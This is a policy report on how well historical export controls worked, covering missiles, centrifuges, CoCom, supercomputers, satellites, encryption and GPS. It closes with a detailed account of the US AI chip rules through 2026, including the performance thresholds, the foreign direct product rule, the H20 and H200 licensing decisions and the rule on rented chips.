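The United States loosened its own reading of the regime. Lowenstein Sandler's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*, a law firm's commentary, notes that President Trump's first administration made an exception for drone exports. This 2020 change relaxed the treatment of slower drones, and in 2025 the State Department went further by reviewing large drones more like aircraft than missiles. An Arms Control Association article had already described the underlying problem for missiles, which is that as more suppliers join a control, the few that stay outside face less competition and so have a strong reason not to join.

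### Years of delay and final outcomes

The table gives the time that passed in each case. Only part of it, at most, is delay that the controls caused.

| Case | What suppliers withheld | Time that passed | Outcome | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's centrifuges | Designs and parts | More than 20 years from Khan's theft to the 1998 tests | Nuclear weapons | Stolen designs and purchases abroad shortened the work, and Pakistan chose when to test |
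| Libya's centrifuges | The same | Decades of interest in a bomb | Libya gave up the programme in 2003 | Weak institutions, sanctions and a wish for better relations with the West |
| Condor II | Guidance, motors, materials and expertise | 6 years from the start of the MTCR to dismantling | Project ended | Loss of Iraqi money, economic crisis and a new president |
| India's cryogenic engine | Technology for making it | About 20 years | An Indian version flew in 2014 | A hard technology, an abandoned earlier design and a wrongful arrest |
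| Large armed drones | American drones | Little, once China began to sell | Buyers went to China | China was outside the MTCR |
| Turkish drone camera | A Canadian camera | Weeks until tests of a replacement | Turkey used its own camera | Aselsan had started work before the ban |

These cases are well known partly because their outcomes were clear, and a different selection could make the controls look better or worse. Karp (2012) reports in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* that more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rockets in the late 1970s. Most of them do not have such missiles today. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, Spector (2018) counts roughly a dozen countries as the most serious remaining concerns and credits the regime with much of this restraint. Spector's list of successes includes projects in Brazil, South Africa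 and Taiwan, as well as Condor II.

Spector also concedes that outside events helped in virtually all of these cases. Some countries changed leaders, some became safer when the Cold War ended, and many wanted to join the Western economy. Spector lists India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan as the regime's most serious setbacks. All five were outside the regime when they expanded their missile forces, and all had rivals they feared. The states that gave up their missiles generally had less reason to want them, so a simple count of successes and failures mixes the effects of the controls with those of politics.

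A study of active programmes has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out governments that decided not to start one after seeing how hard it would be to get parts. Kemp's 21 centrifuge programmes can show that determined states found a way around the controls, but they provide little evidence about states that never tried. Most of those states were probably not interested, so it would be just as wrong to credit the controls with stopping them all.

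### What the delay was good for

Stopping a programme may be too strict a test. Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, concludes that the regime may weaken a state's determination for a time but cannot prevent it from eventually building missiles. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, allows that controls may slow a programme or raise its cost, even though newer suppliers such as North Korea largely escape them. The value of a delay depends on what happens during the extra years.

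The extra years were decisive in Argentina because the missile was still unfinished when the government's priorities changed, so Menem had little to give up and much to gain. Libya similarly gave up a centrifuge programme that had never produced a bomb. Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2019) argues that the United States should make nuclear weapons harder to acquire and make it easier for states to surrender their programmes. The two policies support each other, because a leader can more easily abandon a project that is late and over budget than a finished weapon that the armed forces rely on.

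In India's case, the suppliers changed their policy. The United States signed a civil nuclear agreement with India in 2008, and the MTCR admitted India in 2016 without asking it to give up its long-range missiles. By then India had its own rocket engine. Years of denied exports had won no Indian concession on missiles and had given ISRO a lasting reason to distrust foreign suppliers.

Controls can also make a programme harder to influence. In an interview about *Atomic Backfires*, co-editor Stephen Herzog describes Daniel Salisbury's chapter on this problem. According to the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, controls can encourage a state to make parts at home, improve its smuggling networks and turn to less scrupulous suppliers. Herzog concludes that governments should focus more on why states want nuclear weapons than on what they can buy, which is close to Kemp's position.

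The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) limited which missiles countries could buy, but it did not stop North Korea from developing long-range ones. In 1992 an American official who praised the MTCR said that the only missile still on the market was the Scud, which was "basically scaled-up WWII technology". This was a real achievement, because buyers were getting worse missiles than they wanted. But the official also named North Korea, which was selling Scud-type missiles to Iran and Syria, as the biggest missile proliferation problem. North Korea's relations with the United States never improved for long, and it kept developing missiles. A quarter of a century later it had tested one that could reach at least the western United States, about 8,000 kilometres away.

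## What happened when computers, satellites and encryption were controlled?

Controls on computers, communications satellites and encryption software are the closest precedent for controls on AI chips and models. Both groups of goods have many more customers than missile engines or centrifuges do, most of them civilian, and their makers keep improving them for commercial reasons.

### What CoCom kept from the Soviet bloc

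CoCom, the Western committee that came before Wassenaar, started work in 1949. According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), its lists covered computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Members could ask for an exception to sell a listed item that had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use, and in the 1970s they asked thousands of times a year. One exception let an American firm sell machines for making precision ball bearings to the Soviet Union, and these probably helped the Soviets build more accurate missiles.

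The Soviet Union also stole Western technology that it could not buy. The KGB set up a department for this in 1963, and by the early 1980s the department had about 1,000 agents. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had obtained came through its intelligence services. Technology clearly got past CoCom's controls, but the Soviet Union's reliance on spies suggests that it could not simply order most of what it wanted.

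### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1983 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union milling machines for shaping submarine propellers. The Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computerised controllers. The deal was worth $17 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, but the paperwork disguised the equipment. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Japan's trade ministry registered it as an older model that was not on the control list, and Norway's trade ministry registered it as spare parts for a civilian plant.

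Toshiba Machine had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that a Norwegian investigation later named suspected violators in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain too. A firm that believes its competitors are breaking the rules expects to lose business by obeying them, so one violation in a supplier group can lead to others.

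King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* gives two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of a company involved in the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then went to CoCom. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's recollection, puts the first American protest to Japan in the first half of 1986. Japan denied everything until 1987. Congress passed sanctions against the two companies in August 1988, about four years after the sale.

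Nobody has established how much damage the sale did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, American officials first said the machines had made Soviet propellers quieter, then contradicted one another about whether the propellers had improved before or after the sale. One estimate put the damage at $30 billion. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the American diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton calls the main claim behind that estimate hyperbolic because it assumed the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

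### How far behind were Soviet computers, and why?

American officials disagreed about the size of the Soviet lag as well as its cause.

| Who made the estimate | Date it refers to | Field | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, head of export controls at the Pentagon | 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| Defense Department | Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 years |
| Defense Department | Mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years |
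| CIA | 1986 | Semiconductor industry | 8 to 9 years |

Mountain believed the controls had contributed to the American lead. According to Merton, the CIA thought they were only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, report that even studies designed to measure the effect of the controls found no substantial evidence of one. They add that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again ten years later, and the gap never closed. This is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's figures, according to which Soviet acquisitions halved the American lead. If the department was right, access to Western technology mattered, and tighter controls would have preserved more of the lead.

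The Soviet economy made poor use of what it obtained. According to Galeev and Sastry, Soviet archives show that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Many of the 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold the country stood idle years later, and a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices still copied their drawings by hand.

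In 1967 the Soviet government also decided to import foreign computers and copy them, and it abandoned much of its original design work. According to Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010), this decision came within months of the United States relaxing its policy to allow licences for production lines of low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western model and equipped a factory to make it, Western firms were making newer ones. Partial access may therefore have held Soviet computing back more than a complete embargo would have, although Cappiello doubts that Soviet designers could have caught up on their own.

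Olena Tregub and Marc DeVore argue that the Soviet Union "couldn't fully circumvent" CoCom, according to Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025). Merton suggests that the strongest indirect evidence that the controls worked is how hard Moscow lobbied against them. They probably raised the cost of Soviet military electronics and delayed some of them. But the Soviet Union struggled to use new technology, and Lind and Mastanduno argue that China is far better at absorbing what it obtains.

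### Supercomputer limits that ordinary machines overtook

In the 1980s American firms made almost all of the world's few supercomputers. Governments controlled their export according to speed, which by the 1990s American officials were measuring in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), calculated from a machine's specifications. McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) and BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) record how often officials had to raise the limit.

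| Year | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 (announced) | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2003 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, fast enough that many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule. Officials tended to act late. Washington Monthly describes a separate, lower limit of 12.5 MTOPS in the early 1990s, about the speed of a common office computer. In 1993 manufacturers were preparing to sell machines with chips up to 16 times as fast.

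Buyers could also combine small computers into a large one, so raising the limit more promptly would not have solved the problem. In a cluster, software divides a calculation into parts, sends them over a network to many ordinary machines and combines the results. *Export Controls* (2000), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a country subject to the limit.

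Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that people all over the world knew how to build a cluster, but that running one was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate calculations by hand. Clusters were also less suitable for problems whose parts constantly exchange data. The control could still inconvenience a weapons laboratory, but it could no longer limit the total computing power a country acquired.

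The government had some warning of this. Seymour Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford University concluded in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that some computers could not be controlled effectively. According to an earlier GAO report, they estimated that controlling computers below about 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive. The government adopted that figure for civilian buyers in 1996, and ordinary machines soon exceeded it as well.

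### The refusal of Intel chips in 2015

By 2013 China had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, built by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university. It used 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators, which speed up heavy calculation. It ran at more than 33 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). Its owners planned to double its theoretical peak to 110 petaflops in 2015 by adding more Intel chips, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*.

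Intel told the American authorities about the plan in 2014, and that August they replied that it would need an export licence, according to Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades*. Intel applied and the government refused, the company confirmed to The Register (2015). In February 2015 the Commerce Department put NUDT and three national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The notice, quoted in Samuel's *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers* (2015), linked them to "nuclear explosive activities". The listing also stopped sales by Nvidia, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*.

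A faster computer isn't enough to design a modern nuclear bomb. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that simulations of nuclear explosions rely on data from real tests, which few countries have. China had this data, so it had more to gain from a faster computer than a country that had never tested a nuclear weapon.

In June 2016 a new Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking. It reached 93 petaflops on the standard test, almost three times Tianhe-2's score, using 40,960 processors designed in China. The export control appeared to have backfired within about a year. Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) had predicted that blocking Intel's sales would stimulate Chinese processor development.

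But the dates make it very unlikely that the refusal produced TaihuLight. The machine took first place only 22 months after the United States demanded a licence, and engineers usually need several years to design an advanced processor, manufacture it and build a supercomputer around it. An earlier chip from the same Chinese family, ShenWei, was already running a supercomputer in Jinan in 2011. An NUDT director quoted in insideHPC's *Feds Restrict Intel Processors in China* (2015) said China had also planned to have a 100-petaflop machine by the end of its 2011–2015 five-year plan. The Wuxi centre that housed TaihuLight was not among the four on the 2015 list.

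Tianhe-2 is a better test of the refusal's effect. NUDT replaced the Intel accelerators with its own, the Matrix-2000, and kept the existing Intel processors. The upgraded machine entered the ranking in June 2018, about three years later than planned, with a peak of about 100 petaflops. NUDT had presented the accelerator's design in July 2015, so it must have begun work before the blacklisting. The refusal therefore delayed one machine by up to three years and gave a Chinese chip a guaranteed customer.

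The ban did not keep American processors out of Chinese military laboratories. Lind and Mastanduno report that China's National University of Defense Technology got around it to obtain Xeon chips for other supercomputers. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory also acquired American chips of types that anyone could buy on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In June 2019 the United States added the supercomputer maker Sugon and an institute in Wuxi to the blacklist, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

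### Satellites on the munitions list

American firms used to launch satellites on Chinese rockets because the launches were cheap. After launch failures in 1995 and 1996, two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the failures. The House of Representatives set up a committee to examine allegations that the two firms had passed on technology in the process. This mattered because technology that makes a space rocket more reliable can also make a missile more reliable. Congress then moved commercial communications satellites to the US Munitions List, which covers military goods, from March 1999.

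Satellites now came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also apply to parts. A European company that put one controlled American component in a satellite needed American permission to send it to another country, and in practice could not get it for a launch in China. The French-led manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by designing satellites without such parts, advertised as "ITAR-free". A Chinese rocket launched one of these satellites, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. The company later dropped the line because some of its American suppliers had wrongly told it that their parts were not controlled. One supplier, Aeroflex, agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports.

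The American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, according to Merton, who blames the controls for strengthening European competitors. The comparison overstates their effect because it begins four years before the rule. Demand for satellites also collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers were merging into larger firms. Operators typically order only a couple of dozen large satellites a year, so a few contracts can change the shares substantially. Even so, nobody would have designed an ITAR-free satellite without the rule, so American firms must have lost some sales because of it.

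In January 2013 Congress let the president take satellites off the munitions list, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial ones back to the Commerce Department's list. Exports to China remained banned. The American share has since recovered to about 50%, but Merton attributes this mainly to policies that encouraged commercial space companies. The controls deprived China's launch industry of most of its Western customers but did not keep China out of the satellite business. In 2007 it launched a communications satellite it had built for Nigeria.

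### Encryption and the printed page

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The longer the key, the more possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption software as a munition, and companies could easily export mass-market products only if the key was no longer than 40 bits. That allows about a trillion keys, few enough that in 1995 a researcher in France using about 120 workstations found the key to a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

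Strong encryption had already spread abroad by then. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and people in other countries were soon downloading it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book. The export rules did not apply to printed books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy, scan the pages and rebuild the program. The State Department had likewise let a cryptography textbook be exported freely while restricting a floppy disk that contained the same code.

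Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department said he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected code as speech and that the government could not require permission before publication. A district judge agreed, as did two of the three judges on an appeals panel in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein had won in practice, but the case left no binding precedent from the appeals court.

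In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a single technical review. People who published source code openly only had to notify the government. Foreign competition probably influenced the decision at least as much as the court case did. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and American software firms were complaining that they were losing sales to foreign competitors because of the rules.

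The controls did have some effect on ordinary users. A determined person could always obtain PGP, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and outside the United States that was often weak for much of the 1990s. In 2015, long after the rule ended, security researchers found that an attacker could still trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using the old export-grade keys.

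### Satellite navigation and the possibility of denial

The American military owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and has let civilians worldwide use its signal for free since the 1980s. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver might be wrong by up to 100 metres. It then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region.

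Fear of being denied GPS was one reason Europe built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. The European Commission proposed it in 1999, arguing that Europe should not depend on a system controlled by another country's armed forces. The United States objected, partly because an enemy might use Galileo's signals in a war. European governments, which also wanted orders for European industry, approved the project in 2002, and it began to offer services in December 2016.

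China approved its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. Retired Chinese officers have said that the military lost its GPS signal while firing missiles near Taiwan in 1996, although there is no public proof that the United States interfered with it. The incident may have added urgency to BeiDou, which was already under way. China joined Galileo in 2003 but was shut out of its more sensitive parts. BeiDou began to serve the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020.

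Europe and China set out to replace GPS without waiting for a ban, because an army that guides its weapons with another country's signal has to plan for losing it. They spent many years and billions of euros and dollars on their own systems, even though GPS was free to use. Because a buyer may start looking for alternatives well before the seller refuses anything, it is harder to date the effects of an export control.

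### Why some controls failed in months and others lasted decades

In 1976, a Pentagon task force wrote that "technology is not science and it is not products." Its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chip company Texas Instruments, wanted the government to worry less about finished products and more about the know-how needed to design and manufacture them.

Using encryption software takes almost no know-how, and a copy of PGP works as well as the original, which is why control over encryption failed so quickly. A cluster of ordinary computers takes some skill to run, but by the late 1990s people in many countries had that skill. A chip factory takes far more. Levin and colleagues argue that, in computing, getting the equipment was trivial compared with finding and organising the people to use it. Soviet managers lacked such experience in other industries too. At one chemical plant, they made the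 British exporters change the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise.

People can carry know-how across a border. Two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, settled in the Soviet Union in the 1950s and made breakthroughs in computing there, but Galeev and Sastry call such cases anomalies. China has recruited specialists from leading foreign chip companies. The value of withholding know-how therefore depends on whether the people who have it move abroad.

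The effect of a control also depends on what the buyer can already do. European firms knew how to build satellites before 1999 and only had to replace some parts. NUDT was already designing an accelerator when the United States refused to let it buy Intel's. Both controls came late enough that the buyers had little left to develop.

Controlling know-how also hampers civilian industry, which relies on the same skills. Bucy's task force wanted to control even commercial computers because it thought using them would better prepare Soviet society for advanced technology. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that, according to *The Economist*, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places".

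## How do the controls on AI chips work?

The American chip rules of October 2022 covered only the fastest AI chips, the supercomputers that use them and the machines that make them, whereas the Pentagon had once tried to control personal computers. In its revision a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) explained that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems. BIS has rewritten the rules repeatedly, at first because chip designers found ways around them and later because the government changed its mind about how much computing power China should be able to buy.

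### Total processing performance

American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 also comes to about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length lets officials compare chips whose makers quote speeds for numbers of different lengths. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest figure counts.

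Chipmakers often advertise double the speed by assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. The rules don't count this doubling. An exporter can work out TPP from a data sheet, much as officials in the 1990s worked out a computer's MTOPS. But TPP measures only arithmetic speed and not how fast a chip fetches data from memory, which Nvidia later made use of.

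### Chips designed just under the line

In October 2022, entry 3A090 of the control list required a licence only for chips that had both a processing speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train leading models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second, met both thresholds.

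Nvidia therefore had to reduce only the speed of the links between its chips. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Both chips were legal to export to China and only slightly worse for training than the originals. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

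In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed test and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon that does the calculating. Since then, the entry has had two tiers for processors.

| Tier of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
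| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The lower tier applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could send these to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, if officials did not object.

The density test prevents manufacturers from avoiding the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,950, well below 4,800, and a customer could buy four times as many. But the quarter would have the same density as the full chip, so it would still fall in the upper tier. To get below the density limits, a designer has to spread the same computing power over more silicon, which costs more.

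The published speeds of three Nvidia chips show where the lines fall.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Status under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper tier |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside both tiers |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, with a TPP 32 points below the limit. The chip has as much silicon as the H100 but only 15% of its calculating speed. Its memory is faster, though, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350 for the H100. To generate text, a language model has to read its weights from memory again for each new word, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic does. This made the H20 good for inference, although it was poor for training.

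The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to some 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Applications for most of these countries had a presumption of approval. The requirement covered exports to Chinese companies abroad as well, and applications for those exports had a presumption of denial.

BIS received 43 public comments on its first rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but said that it had simplified the calculations. Others wanted more warning before a rule took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking tools and parts for supercomputers. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cited press reports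 that the rules would be updated at least once a year. Exporters thus had to plan for limits that the government expected to change, and their Chinese customers had a reason to buy early.

### Chips made abroad with American technology

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. An ordinary export control would not cover chips that went from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. The United States controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made entirely abroad.

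A foreign-made AI chip comes under American jurisdiction if it meets the specifications on the control list and was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment comes from such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A processor designed in Shanghai and made by TSMC in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence before it can be shipped to Shanghai, even if it contains no American parts.

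The foreign direct product rule is much harder to avoid than the American satellite controls, which European manufacturers escaped by leaving out American components. To avoid the rule, a chip factory would have to replace the American machines on its production line, some of which have no equal elsewhere, and risk its business with American customers. The United States still depends on other countries to let it check what happens to the goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* notes that the October 2022 package warned of tighter restrictions on companies whose governments prevent such checks.

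A chip factory, or foundry, may not know who will end up with the chips it makes. In 2024 researchers took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the American blacklist, and found silicon that TSMC had made, apparently for a different Chinese customer. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries must now presume that any advanced logic chip they make for an outside designer falls in the upper tier of 3A090 and so needs a licence, unless they can show otherwise.

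The foundry could rebut this presumption if BIS had approved the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attested that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). A foundry can't easily test how fast a customer's product will run, but it can estimate the number of transistors from the design. In April 2026 BIS (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval.

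### Chipmaking tools and memory

A country that can make advanced chips at home has no need to import them, so the October 2022 rules also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories. The restrictions applied to factories making any of three kinds of chip: processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, working memory with features of 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. The rules also limited the supply of know-how by requiring American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence to support such a factory, even when the equipment came from another country.

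The United States could not restrict China's access to chipmaking tools alone, because some of the most important ones come from the Netherlands and Japan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which are needed for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship one to China. ASML's older immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, can also make fairly advanced chips if the factory prints each layer in several passes, but this costs more and causes more defects.

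The three governments reached an understanding in early 2023. That July, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, coating, etching and inspecting silicon. The Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's newest immersion machines. Japan's rule doesn't name China, but it makes exports easier to a list of about 40 friendly countries that doesn't include China.

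BIS revised the American controls on chipmaking equipment in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, issued alongside the chip rule in October 2023. It also claimed authority over some slightly older ASML machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of these machines in September 2024 and added equipment for measuring and inspecting chips to its controls in April 2025.

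On 2 December 2024 BIS added two more foreign direct product rules, according to Faegre Drinker (2024), a law firm. One covers chipmaking tools made abroad and bound for China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a wider range of goods for certain blacklisted factories and their suppliers. BIS blacklisted 140 more organisations the same day, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries were exempt from both new rules, but South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not. The exemption rewards governments that write their own controls, since their companies then deal with officials at home instead of in Washington.

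The December 2024 package also extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes this as closing a possible loophole. A Chinese company that made its own AI processors would still have needed HBM to supply them with data, and nearly all of it came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The rule covers any stack that can move more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. BIS set the limit low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production.

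The United States applies its controls to the Korean memory makers through the foreign direct product rule, because these companies use American tools. They also have large memory factories in China that need a steady supply of those tools. The factories used to import them under a standing US authorisation, but the United States withdrew it at the end of 2025 and approved imports for 2026 only. The companies now depend on Washington to renew its approval each year.

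### From worldwide limits to sales of the H200

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies could import them freely. Most other countries were each limited to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, up to the end of 2027, unless the buyer obtained a special authorisation. China and other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. The same rule included the control on model weights.

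Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Chip companies and friendly governments protested, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not repeal it until November 2026, so a worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months. Morrison Foerster report that it was unclear which of the rule's clarifications of earlier guidance still held.

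The government treated the H20 just as inconsistently. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip would need a licence for China after all, because of its fast memory and links. In July it promised to grant the licences, and it later agreed to do so in return for a share of the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China a chip well below the best would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

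BIS's rule of January 2026 went much further, allowing case-by-case review of applications to export the H200 only nine months after the government had stopped sales of the H20. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. BIS changed only how its officials handle applications, so the thresholds in 3A090 are the same as before and the H200's TPP is still more than three times the upper one.

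To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named AMD's MI325X as another example of a chip that qualifies, though its TPP of about 20,900 is only just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. To guard against chips designed to fit under the limits, BIS this time also required that the product already be on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.

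The applicant must meet the conditions on supply, testing and screening, and must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Since January 2026, a Chinese company has therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

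In November, a House of Representatives committee published records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. BIS had approved the licences between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark them "Approved, not shipped", so they are evidence of a change in policy but not of deliveries.

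In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It restated a requirement that had applied since late 2023, but that exporters had some reason to doubt because of confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance covered only chips that a Chinese company would own or receive, and did not stop the company from renting chips.

### The rule on rented chips

Renting was legal because BIS's definition of an export did not include it. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

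BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

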